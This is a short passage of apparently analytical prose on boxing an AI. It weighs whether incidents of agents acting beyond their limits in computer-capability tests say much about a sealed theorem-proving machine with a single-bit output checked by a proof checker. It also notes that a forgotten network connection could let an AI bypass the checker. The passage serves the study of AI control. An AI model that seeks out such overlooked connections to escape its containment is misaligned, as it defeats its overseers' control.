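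These incidents are much weaker evidence about a box with a one-bit channel. The agents could run programs and take many kinds of action, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do with computers. An AI that only proves theorems needs no internet connection, tools or accounts, so its overseers can remove them all. None of the agents had to get past a proof checker, and we can't estimate from the incidents how often a sealed machine with a single output would fail.

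The overseers would still have to make sure that nothing else was connected, including anything they had used to install or update the AI or repair the computer. An AI that found a forgotten network connection could bypass the checker.
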